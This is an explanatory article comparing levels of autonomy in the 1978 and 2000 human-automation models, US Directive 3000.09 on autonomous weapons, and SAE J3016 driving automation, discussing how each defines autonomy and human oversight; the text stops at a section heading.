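# Levels of autonomy for vehicles, medical devices and weapons compared

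## What an autonomy scale measures, and the models of 1978 and 2000

A level of autonomy, or automation, is a class in a scheme that sorts machines by how they divide a task with people. Three such schemes cover machines that can injure or kill. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of a 2012 directive numbered 3000.09, sorts weapons by whether the machine or an operator selects the targets. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016 and first published in 2014, sorts driving features into six levels by who drives, who takes over when the automation fails, and under what conditions it works. In 2017, a group of researchers proposed six levels for surgical robots, from no autonomy to full autonomy.

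The word "autonomous" means something different for vehicles, medical devices and weapons. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can halt it. On the surgical scale, a robot has "task autonomy" if it performs one specific task that a person starts. SAE International avoids the word, even for a car that needs no driver. The same division of labour between person and machine can therefore be called autonomous in one field and not in another. Most of the terms needed to explain why come from two older models, from 1978 and 2000.

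### Ten levels for an undersea arm

The 1978 model was developed for undersea teleoperators, which are machines with sensors and arms that a person steers from a distance. In the 1970s, engineers wanted them to take over work from divers, who were dying in the North Sea at an alarming rate. Nobody could yet build a robot that would do one-off underwater jobs by itself, so the realistic course was to add some computer help to a machine under human control. That left open how much help to add, and what kind. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed what was known about such systems and set out ten levels of automation. The table paraphrases the 2000 wording of these levels, the version later writers usually reprint.

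| Level | Who does what | What changes from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes every decision and takes every action | |
| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of alternatives | The machine generates the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the set to a few | The machine discards options |
| 4 | The computer suggests one | The person judges a proposal instead of comparing several |
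| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The machine acts |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Silence counts as consent |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person | The chance to stop the action beforehand is gone |
| 8 | The computer informs the person only if asked | The person has to know to ask |
| 9 | The computer informs the person only if it decides to | The machine controls what the person learns |
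| 10 | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The person has no part left |

The levels of the scale track several different things. From level 2 to level 4, the machine takes over more of the choice of action. At level 5 it also carries out the action, but only if the operator approves. At level 6 it proceeds unless the operator stops it, so an inattentive operator no longer prevents the action. From level 7 upward the machine acts in much the same way but reports less to the operator afterwards. For a reader who cares mainly about who can prevent an action, the large change is between levels 5 and 7, and the higher levels add little.

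The bottom of the scale also changed between 1978 and 2000. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), a case study of software that extracts information from text, the lowest levels in 1978 had the person carry out the whole process until the computer took over to execute the decision. That was a sensible starting point for an undersea arm, which people can move only through a machine, but it differs from the "no assistance" at the bottom of the 2000 scale.

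An experimental arm at MIT from the same years shows how the wording of the scale affects where a machine is placed on it. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut, recorded that position, and recorded a half turn. The operator then added an instruction to pull and a test of the force. If the force exceeded a preset level, the nut was still on the thread and the arm should turn it again; otherwise, the nut was free. A further routine dropped the nut in a box, and one button ran the whole sequence. The computer sensed the force, determined whether the nut was free and moved the arm, but it chose nothing, because the operator had written the whole plan. The arm would seem to belong at the very bottom of the scale as worded in 1978. It hardly fits anywhere under the 2000 wording, since the computer proposes no options but plainly gives assistance.

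### Four ratings instead of one

Rating each part of the job separately removes the difficulty. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed this in 2000 in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, which splits a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each function can have any level from 1 to 10, regardless of the levels of the others. The MIT arm rates low on selecting and high on implementing, which is roughly accurate.

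The 2000 model was intended for designers, who would pick a level for each function and then consider how it would affect human performance, how reliable the automation was, and how serious a mistake would be. One example was the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots when their aircraft is in danger of flying into the ground.

REsCUE, a tool for executive coaching described in *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022), shows how far the level of automation can differ between functions. In executive coaching, a coach helps a client think through problems in conversation. The software records the client's nonverbal behaviour and picks out moments that are unusual for that client. The coach works out what these moments might mean and decides whether to respond, for example by asking another question. The paper rates REsCUE at level 10 for both acquiring and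 analysing information, and at level 1 for both selecting and implementing an action.

A buyer or regulator who wants a single number could average REsCUE's four ratings, (10 + 10 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 5.5. That falls between a computer that acts on approval and one that acts unless somebody vetoes, but REsCUE never acts. Using its highest rating would put it at 10, among machines that ignore the person. Rating only the choice, which the ten descriptions are mostly about, would put it at 1 and imply that it gives no help, although it does the recording and analysis by itself. A machine rated 1 on the information side and 10 on the action side would also average 5.5, but it would act, without asking, on whatever people had told it. A mistake by REsCUE may lead a coach to ask a pointless question, while the other machine would already have acted on its mistake.

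A system rated low for automation of action can still do harm if it is rated high for automation of analysis, because a person who chooses from options a machine has filtered depends on the filter. This is already true at level 3 of the 1978 scale, where the computer discards some options.

Both models are still in use. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey of developers, builds on the four functions. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the ten levels to software that helps people explore data, and found only five of them in the literature, with few examples of agents that select and execute an action themselves. The models have held up well for describing systems, but less well for predicting how operators will behave. In a response to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning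 agreed that models of types and levels may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the predictions conflict with real-life observations. Matthew Johnson and colleagues object to dividing functions between people and machines at all, arguing that the two often work on parts that do not separate cleanly. They want designers to support this interdependence. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

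### Numbers that rank and numbers that only name

A nominal scale only names categories, while an ordinal scale also ranks them from less to more. IBM's *Variable measurement level*, a guide for users of statistical software, gives postal codes as an example of a nominal scale and degrees of customer satisfaction as an example of an ordinal one. As postal codes show, categories can be numbered without being ranked.

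The ten levels of 1978 are ordinal. Level 8 involves more automation than level 4, but not necessarily twice as much, and the step from 4 to 5 may differ in size from the step from 8 to 9. Strictly, then, the average of 5.5 was not legitimate, though people do average ratings like these. The model of 2000 provides only a partial ranking. One system is clearly more automated than another if it scores at least as high on all four functions and higher on at least one. REsCUE and its mirror image each score higher than the other on some function, so neither ranks above the other until somebody decides how much each function matters, and the model contains no such weights.

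A level number also has meaning only within its own scheme. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025), which compares scales from driving, aviation, space and elsewhere, includes a scale with eight levels of delegation between a manager and a delegate, which differ by who analyses, who decides and who acts. Level 1 on that scale is what most others number 0. At level 7 the delegate reports back only if the action failed, a step that most other schemes leave out. Even within one scheme, level 3 may not rank above level 2, since SAE International describes its own numbered levels as nominal.

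### Automation and autonomy

Automation is easier to define than autonomy. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) defines it as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. This definition depends only on who used to do the job, not on how clever the device is or how much freedom it has.

The word "autonomy" has at least three senses, which SAE International lists to explain why its standard avoids the word. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence long used "autonomous" for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. The usage then broadened to cover everything a system does, making the word a synonym for "automated". In law, autonomy means self-governance, and even the most advanced driving system is not autonomous in that sense, because it runs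 on algorithms and obeys its users' commands. A vehicle that needs outside data to do its work is not self-sufficient, as the robotics sense requires, and SAE International would call it "cooperative" however little its passengers have to do.

The military definition fits none of these senses exactly. A weapon that selects and attacks targets after activation has some independence in the robotics sense, because it makes the selection without its operator. But it need not be self-governing in the legal sense, and someone else has decided what counts as a target. Autonomy also does not imply artificial intelligence, and a high level on a scale is not evidence that a machine is sophisticated. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* points out that components much simpler than an AI system can provide many autonomy functions.

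### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about weapons use a shorter scale with three positions. A human is in the loop if the person must approve each action, on the loop if the person can watch and stop the machine, and out of the loop otherwise. Level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's older scale, where the computer waits for approval, has a human in the loop. Level 6, which gives the person limited time for a veto, comes closest to a human on the loop. Level 7 is harder to place because the person learns of each action too late to stop it, but perhaps in time to stop the next. The older scale describes single decisions, so a supervisor who watches a continuing process does not fit neatly into any of its levels.

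Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use "in the loop" differently from weapons lawyers. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) classifies supervising an automated system, monitoring it, and accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as forms of out-of-the-loop performance. An operator who approves every shot is therefore in the loop for a weapons lawyer but out of it for Kaber and Endsley. The lawyer is concerned with authority, meaning whether the machine may proceed without the person, while Kaber and Endsley are concerned with the person's involvement in the work itself. A person can keep full authority to step in but have become too detached from the work to use that authority well.

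Taking back control also has mechanical difficulties. When an operator of the MIT arm seized control mid-routine, the positions of the hand controller and the arm no longer matched, so the designers had to build a separate "takeover" state to switch from one kind of control to the other.

People in aviation have argued for years over whether pilots and controllers should stay in the loop. According to an article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, this is a false choice, and the real question is which level of automation to use. That is reasonable, but a level describes only what its scale measures.

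### Four questions to ask of any scale

A level of autonomy may describe a whole machine, one feature of it, one function or one task. The review of visual analytics includes a program that operates at different levels because one of its modules offers a single suggestion and others do not. A single rating for the whole program would have to use one module's level or obscure the differences between them.

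Autonomy scales measure different things, so two scales can put the same machine at opposite ends without either being wrong. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale is based on options, approvals, vetoes and reports, while the 2000 model measures the machine's share in each of four functions. Other schemes are based on who takes over after a failure, or on how many conditions the machine works in.

Different parties can assign a system's class. The rating of REsCUE comes from the paper that presents it, while the reviewers of visual analytics rated other people's systems from published descriptions. A manufacturer, a regulator and a military department will know different things about a machine and have different reasons for preferring one class over another.

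Assigning a class to a coaching aid does little more than describe it more clearly. But when the class determines who must approve a machine, or who must stay alert while it operates, people have a reason to argue about the boundaries between classes.

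## Weapons since 2012 in US Directive 3000.09

Under US Directive 3000.09, a weapon's class helps determine whether senior Pentagon officials must approve it before anyone develops or fields it. The directive has no numbered levels. In July 2012, four months before its first version came out, advisers to the Secretary of Defense urged the department to stop using levels of autonomy altogether.

### The advice to abandon levels

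That advice came in the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The Board is a federal committee of independent advisers, and the department had asked its task force to look for ways to use autonomy more aggressively. The task force reviewed many department-funded studies of levels of autonomy and concluded that they did little to help designers and could do harm, because they drew attention to the computer instead of to what the computer and its operator could achieve together.

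Levels also fitted real missions badly. As in the 2000 model, each function can have its own division of labour, and that division may change between phases of a mission. A drone that flies between waypoints by itself while a person studies its pictures is at two levels at once. The Board thought the armed services had misread Thomas Sheridan's early work. His levels described how a person and a machine interact at a given moment, but the services had treated them as a development plan, with each level a harder milestone than the one below.

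According to the Defense Science Board, engineers who work towards the next level of autonomy add functions to the machine and neglect the interfaces that would let operators check what it is doing. The resulting systems handle unexpected events badly, so the services have to add staff to compensate. The Board reported that 170 people might support a single combat air patrol by unmanned aircraft. That figure is weak evidence against using levels, though, because the Board attributed it to demand for patrols that had outgrown the original design.

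The Board also thought that talk of levels added to commanders' fears of machines acting without limits. In its view, people supervise every autonomous system to some degree, and no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is.

Instead of assigning levels, the Board wanted designers to record which functions go to the computer and which to a person, at every rank from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander. They would also record how that split changes during a mission, and what each improvement makes worse. For example, an algorithm that gives the best results in expected conditions may adapt poorly to a surprise. This framework does not give a system a class or number. A design team can work without one, but an official needs one to decide whether a weapon requires extra approval. The directive of November 2012 made such decisions possible by looking mainly at one function,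 the selection of targets.

### A test about one function

The US Department of Defense's current version of the directive, from January 2023, defines three types of weapon system. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets by itself once activated. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system that gives operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. Once activated, a semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

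The directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target after activation. The department's list of functions permitted in a semi-autonomous weapon includes finding, tracking and identifying potential targets, pointing them out to an operator, ranking the targets the operator has selected, timing the shot, and guiding the weapon to the target. A weapon could therefore rate near 10 in the 2000 model for acquiring information, analysing it and implementing the action, and still be semi-autonomous, provided that a person selects the target.

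The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes supervised ones. The operator of a supervised weapon is "on the loop" and can halt it, but the weapon still selects the target. Summaries often attribute three levels of autonomy to the Pentagon and put supervised weapons in the middle, as does Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

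### What the 2023 text changed

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office led on the policy, told Breaking Defense in January 2023 that the new version was "not a major policy change". The document grew from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense found that the additions included ethical principles for AI, a flow chart for deciding which weapons need review, and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision did not radically change the policy, and considers the directive an inadequate answer to the ethical and legal concerns about autonomous weapons. But several smaller changes of wording affect how a weapon is classed.

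Directive 3000.09 referred to a "human operator" and "human-supervised" weapons in 2012. The 2023 version changed these terms to "operator" and "operator-supervised". Its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the new wording does not allow a computer to be the operator.

A more useful change was a definition of "specific target group". The phrase appeared in the 2012 definition of semi-autonomous weapons without an explanation of how large or loose a group could be. The US Department of Defense now defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of vessels. A general class of targets, or a type such as one model of tank, does not qualify.

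The definition of "target selection" also changed. In 2012 it was the determination that a target "is to be engaged", which sounds like a decision. In 2023 it became the identification of a target for engagement, which sounds more like recognition. A computer can plausibly identify a target for engagement even when an officer makes the final decision, so the newer wording makes it a little harder to tell which of them selected the target. The department may not have intended any difference in meaning.

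### Four borderline weapons

To classify a weapon under the directive, one checks that the directive applies, then what the operator has selected by the time of activation, and then what the weapon selects afterwards. If the weapon selects targets, its classification also depends on whether an operator can stop it.

A remotely piloted armed drone is the easiest case to classify. It is semi-autonomous because its crew watch the cameras, decide what to strike and release the weapon, even if the aircraft holds its own course and altitude. Human Rights Watch uses drones of this kind as its example of the class. The directive covers remotely operated platforms only if they are armed. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, including laser-guided ones, so it may cover a drone but not the missile it carries.

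A homing missile that locks on after launch is harder to classify. The operator selects a target, such as a ship, and fires towards it. The missile's seeker switches on only near the end of the flight and homes in on what it finds in its field of view, which the US Department of Defense calls the acquisition basket. No person is choosing a target at that moment, but the department still classes these missiles as semi-autonomous, as long as the crew's tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the basket contains only targets the operator has selected.

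The missile's class therefore depends partly on how people use it. If a crew fired the same missile at a stretch of sea in case an enemy ship was there, the missile would select the target and so fit the autonomous definition. The condition also sets no limit on the risk of finding the wrong target. In a crowded strait, the best available tactics might still leave a considerable chance that the seeker finds a merchant ship first. The definition does not exclude that outcome, though the directive has other safeguards against it, including the law of war and the testing rules.

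A ship's point-defence gun shoots down incoming missiles at short range. In automatic mode it is autonomous, because once the crew switch it on, its radar and computer select threats and fire at them without further intervention. If the crew can stop it, it is operator-supervised. If they set it to wait for approval before each engagement, it is semi-autonomous in that mode, but the department counts a system with both modes as autonomous for the purposes of review.

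The fourth case is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area and dives onto a target with a warhead. Israel's Harpy, in use since the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radars, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The 2023 glossary strengthens that case. If the operator chooses only an area and a type of target, namely radars that are transmitting, the operator has picked a general class and not a specific group, and so has not selected the targets in the sense that the semi-autonomous category requires. The same aircraft could count as semi-autonomous if the operator restricted it to attacking one known radar site.

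| Weapon | What the operator selects | What the weapon selects | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted armed drone | Each target | Nothing | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Missile that locks on after launch | A target or specific group, before launch | The object its seeker finds | Semi-autonomous if tactics keep other objects out of the basket | No |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | When to switch it on | Each incoming threat | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No, because of an exemption for defence |
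| Loitering munition that searches for radars | An area and a type of target | Each radar | Autonomous | Yes |

### Capability and intention

The directive's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap, which matters for newer weapons. An autonomous weapon *can* select targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that can select targets, but whose owners intend to use it only with an operator's approval, fits both definitions.

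The defence company Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks in groups. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each engagement, which would put a person "in the loop". Just Security infers that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on somebody's choice to let it act alone.

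That inference describes the directive's review rules better than its definition of an autonomous weapon, which mentions only what the machine can do. Under the review rules, a semi-autonomous weapon does not need the extra approval if its owners do not intend it to function autonomously in any mode, even if it is able to. The US Department of Defense also forbids commanders to modify or use a weapon in ways that would need the extra approval unless they have obtained it. This rule is sensible, but where the difference between two modes is a software setting, a hardware check will not reveal which class the weapon belongs to on a given day.

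A weapon's class can depend on what it is designed to do after losing radio contact. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, another loitering munition, could go on pursuing a target after the connection failed. The operator had already selected that target, so losing the connection did not change the weapon's class. A drone that responded to jamming by looking for a new target would belong to a different class. In 2012, the US Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they could engage only targets that an authorised person had already selected. The department removed this explicit requirement in 2023. The general rule about modes covers many of the same cases, since a drone designed to choose new targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode. However, the rule is less explicit about what designers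 have to prevent.

Outsiders can rarely tell from the hardware whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the directive. In Libya, government forces used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against convoys and retreating fighters, and a 2021 United Nations report described engagements without a data connection between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous, which its manufacturer, STM, disputes. Under the directive, the answer also depends on whether a person had selected those convoys before the connection ended.

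### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The department requires weapons of every class to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase has been central to the policy since 2012, but neither glossary defines it and there is no scale of levels.

The requirement is deliberately vague. According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations explained in a 2016 statement that the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon's function, the environment in which it operates, the time available and how it might fail. Under the requirement, operators do not have to control a weapon continuously or approve each shot.

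Judgment may therefore come well before the moment of firing. When officials review a proposed weapon, they check that its design allows for human judgment in the planning and use its developers intend. A commander who decides to switch on a ship's gun during an attack, in an area known to be free of friendly aircraft, has exercised judgment about the use of force, even though the gun will select each target. The directive's word "appropriate" leaves open whether that judgment is enough.

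The US Department of Defense is more specific about what should inform the judgment. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The operator's display must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs, and operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must finish its engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended, or else stop or obtain further input. The limit on area was added in 2023; the earlier text covered only time. These rules help a person judge well but do not specify how much of the judging a person must do.

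Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official stated that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That phrase does not appear in the 2023 text. It usually means that a person approves each engagement, but an autonomous weapon by definition needs no such approval. The official may have meant only that a person activates the weapon and remains responsible for it, which is much closer to what the directive requires. Horowitz described the policy more plainly in 2023, telling reporters that it prohibits no particular weapon system.

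Flexibility is reasonable because no single rule would suit every weapon. If a person had to approve every shot, a ship could not defend itself against a dozen missiles arriving together, but a rule loose enough for the ship's gun would be too loose for a weapon that searches for vehicles near a town. But nobody outside the department can tell from the text alone whether a given weapon fails the requirement. According to Just Security, the rival phrase "meaningful human control" is no better defined.

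### Who must approve, and who is exempt

Some autonomous weapons need an extra approval, called senior review, before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon at both stages. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must also approve it before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. In 2012, the three approving officials were the same at both stages, and they included the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs instead of the Vice Chairman.

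At the first stage, the officials examine the design and test plans and check that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second, they check that tests have shown that operators can exercise judgment with the weapon as built, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or likely countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

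The US Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend installations with personnel, or vehicles and vessels with people aboard, against attacks that are urgent or that come in overwhelming numbers, provided they target materiel
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, also against materiel targets
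- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some forms of electronic jamming

The ship's gun belongs to the second group. The third group was new in 2023 and matters because navies and armies are fielding more uncrewed craft. In 2012 the exemption for defence covered only crewed platforms and installations, and excluded weapons that select humans as targets. The 2023 version has a similar limit, exempting only weapons that select materiel as targets. It also allows a networked defensive weapon to be located away from the installation it protects.

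Exempt weapons do not need the signatures of the three senior officials, but they still go through testing, legal review and the ordinary process for buying arms. The department also requires a written record of the finding that a weapon is exempt. Exemption depends on a weapon's class and also on who can intervene, what the weapon defends and what it attacks. For example, an autonomous gun on a ship needs no senior review, while an autonomous weapon that searches for and attacks radars does.

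In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review at the request of one of the reviewing officials. The 2012 directive also allowed a waiver, but not of the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception. The omission has limited effect because a separate provision, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the military departments to carry out a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon they acquire or modify.

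### Searching within a chosen group

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, so developers have most reason to test the limits of that class. The operator can select a specific group of targets instead of an individual one, and the weapon may then find the members of the group, rank them and decide when to fire. Critics can fairly object that such a weapon in effect chooses whom to strike, since it determines which crew dies if the group has twenty tanks and it can destroy only one.

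The department answers this in its definitions. The operator has already decided that every tank in the formation is a target, so the weapon's choice among them adds no new target. Since 2023 the group has also had to be discrete. "Any armoured vehicle in this valley" describes a class of target rather than a discrete group, so a weapon with those instructions would be autonomous. Just Security treats it as uncertain whether such broad descriptions could qualify, but the glossary explicitly excludes them.

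The harder problem is that a target can change between its selection and the attack. The same article gives a better example of this, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The drones could search the area for single tanks that seem to belong to the original formation. But the formation the operator selected no longer exists, and a lone tank may have come from somewhere else. If one of the drones then attacks unlawfully, it is not obvious whether the commander who approved the original target should be held responsible.

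Under the rule about time and area, the drones have to stop or seek further input if the engagement goes beyond what the commander intended. That helps when the commander has set clear limits, but less when the intention was simply to destroy those tanks, because the drones could then pursue them for some time without exceeding it. How reliably the software can tell one tank from another also matters. A drone that cannot distinguish the chosen tanks from others of the same model is in practice attacking a type of target, whatever the operator intended. The directive relies on testing and review to catch this, and if officials have accepted the semi-autonomous label, the senior officials will not be among those checking.

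### The order of June 2026

The President's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to issue an update to the directive. It also ordered a review every year to keep up with the capabilities of AI. The memorandum's general aim is to speed up the adoption of military AI while keeping commanders accountable for its use. It does not specify which definitions should change, or how.

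The 2012 directive already required the department to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current within five years; otherwise it would expire in November 2022. Its replacement came in January 2023. A yearly review is much more frequent and could let the department fix a definition soon after a new weapon exposes a gap. It could also make the classes less stable for developers, who may spend several years building a weapon.

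The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. No replacement appears to have been published by early December, so the January 2023 text appears to still be in force.

The memorandum followed a public dispute over the same vocabulary. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March, after the company rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. "Fully autonomous" is not one of the directive's terms. A supervised ship's gun is autonomous in the Pentagon's sense, but many people would call a weapon "fully autonomous" only if nobody was watching it. Two parties could therefore sign a contract containing the phrase and disagree about which weapons it covered.

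A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today. In NOTUS, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona called for a "constructive and deliberative" approach before the country runs into trouble. The department could not change a definition in a statute on its own, as it can with one in the directive.

### Whether targeting software is a weapon

The most ambitious proposal for the new text would extend the autonomous class to software. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition, although the decision to strike is moving into the programs that direct them. Ukraine's battlefield software Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers, now combines drone video, satellite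 data and civilian reports. Bondar and Mande expect such software to soon select targets and assign weapons to them without an operator in the loop. They would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in the software commanding one, that can select and engage targets once activated.

Their reasoning starts from the directive's test, which concerns who selects the target, not what the selector is made of. Suppose a program chooses a target and sends a drone to its coordinates, and the drone attacks whatever is there. The drone alone selects nothing, but the program and the drone together select and engage a target without an operator, which fits the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

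The existing text may already cover that arrangement, if officials count the program and the drone as one weapon system. But the US Department of Defense takes its definition of "weapon system" from a general military dictionary, and the directive applies only to weapon systems. A developer could argue that the program only manages information and that the drone only carries out commands. The main advantage of the CSIS proposal is that it would rule out that argument.

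Bondar and Mande also state the idea more broadly, as covering any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That would include a program that sorts satellite images, because an officer may act on what it finds, even though the program neither selects nor engages targets. Bringing such programs under the directive would give up the test that makes the classification workable, and would put a large part of military intelligence through a process meant for weapons. The narrower version is easier to defend. CSIS proposes it to help the United States field autonomous systems faster, with rules that fit them, rather than to restrain their use.

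Neither version deals well with software that recommends targets to a person. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to point out potential targets to an operator, who then decides. Just Security notes that it is unclear how the classes apply to AI agents that combine intelligence and propose courses of action to commanders. A person choosing from a machine's list is limited by what it leaves out, as at the third of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. An officer might also approve every target on the list without time to examine any of them. That officer has determined what to engage under the 2012 wording, but the 2023 wording defines selecting as identifying a target for engagement, so one could argue that the software selected the targets.

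## Driving since 2014 in SAE J3016

Road authorities and car engineers were adopting levels of autonomy at about the time the Defense Science Board was advising the Pentagon to give them up. Traffic law was based on the assumption that every car had a driver who was paying attention. Before car makers could sell systems that did part of the driving, somebody had to work out how much a machine could take over without making that assumption false.

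### German and American predecessors

The German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) set up a project group to find out how far German law allowed automation in cars. Gasser, Arzt and colleagues needed specific systems to assess, so in *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation* they made up examples and sorted them into five degrees by the tasks left to the driver. Their table dates from September 2010, and an English translation followed in 2013.

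| Degree | What the system does | What the driver does | Example | Later SAE level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | Nothing | Steers, accelerates and brakes | | 0 |
| Assisted | Steers or controls speed, within limits | Does the other task and watches permanently | Cruise control that keeps its distance | 1 |
| Partial automation | Does both, for a time or in certain situations | Watches permanently | Motorway assistant | 2 |
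| High automation | Does both, and recognises its own limits | May look away, but takes over when prompted | Motorway chauffeur | 3 |
| Full automation | Does both, and reaches a safe state by itself if nobody takes over | Need not watch | Motorway pilot | 4 |

The three motorway systems would look alike to other drivers because each steers and controls speed up to some maximum. They differ in whether the driver may look away and in what happens if the driver ignores a prompt to take over. The motorway pilot then brakes to a standstill, while the chauffeur cannot always reach a safe state without help.

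BASt concluded that German traffic law required drivers to pay permanent attention and to be able to take control at any time. Partial automation met this requirement, but a driver who stopped watching the traffic, as high and full automation allow, would break the law. J3016 still puts its most important boundary in the same place, between Levels 2 and 3. An international technical regulation was even stricter than the traffic law. It required automatic steering to switch off at little more than 10 km/h, so even the motorway assistant could not have been approved for motorway speeds.

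The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published its own scale in May 2013 in its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*, which was written partly to advise states that wanted to allow tests on their roads. The scale has five levels, numbered 0 to 4. At Level 1 the car automates one function, or several that work independently. At Level 2 at least two functions work together, so the driver can take their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals at the same time. At Level 3 the driver can stop watching the road but is expected to take over when given enough warning to do so comfortably. At Level 4 the car drives a whole trip without needing anyone.

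NHTSA's scale had no separate level for BASt's motorway pilot, which does not need a person to take over if something goes wrong but drives only part of a trip. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, a thesis on automated vehicles, therefore matches SAE's Level 4 to both Level 3 and Level 4 of NHTSA's scale. NHTSA put Google's experimental car at Level 3, and in 2013 it knew of no prototype that could drive on public roads without a driver ready to take control.

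### Five editions

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014) was the first edition of J3016. SAE, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, adopted most of BASt's degrees, numbered them, and added a sixth for a car that can drive anywhere. The first edition fully defined only the three highest levels and described the lower ones as points of reference.

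SAE International's *J3016* (2016) kept the names, numbers and functional distinctions of the original levels. It clarified how Levels 0 to 2 differ and which systems the scheme covers. *J3016* (2018) was updated based on discussions with stakeholders and research projects in Europe and the United States. Meanwhile, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) dropped its own scale. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart for the public, goes up to Level 5.

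SAE wrote the 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They clarified the distinction between Levels 3 and 4, named Levels 1 and 2 "driver support", and added terms for people who help a car remotely. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes how the standard gradually widened from common technical terms to the roles of people, and then to fleets and remote assistance centres.

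In a new edition published in September 2026, SAE International kept the numbers 0 to 5 but replaced the short names with longer descriptors. Level 2, formerly "partial driving automation", is now described as driver support for both steering and speed that needs continual supervision. Level 4, formerly "high driving automation", is now described as automated driving under defined conditions that doesn't require anyone to drive to reduce the risk. SAE cautions that the descriptors are not the definitions. The levels still depend on who performs the driving task and who takes over when something goes wrong. The document has grown from 30 pages in 2016 to 52.

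### What counts as driving

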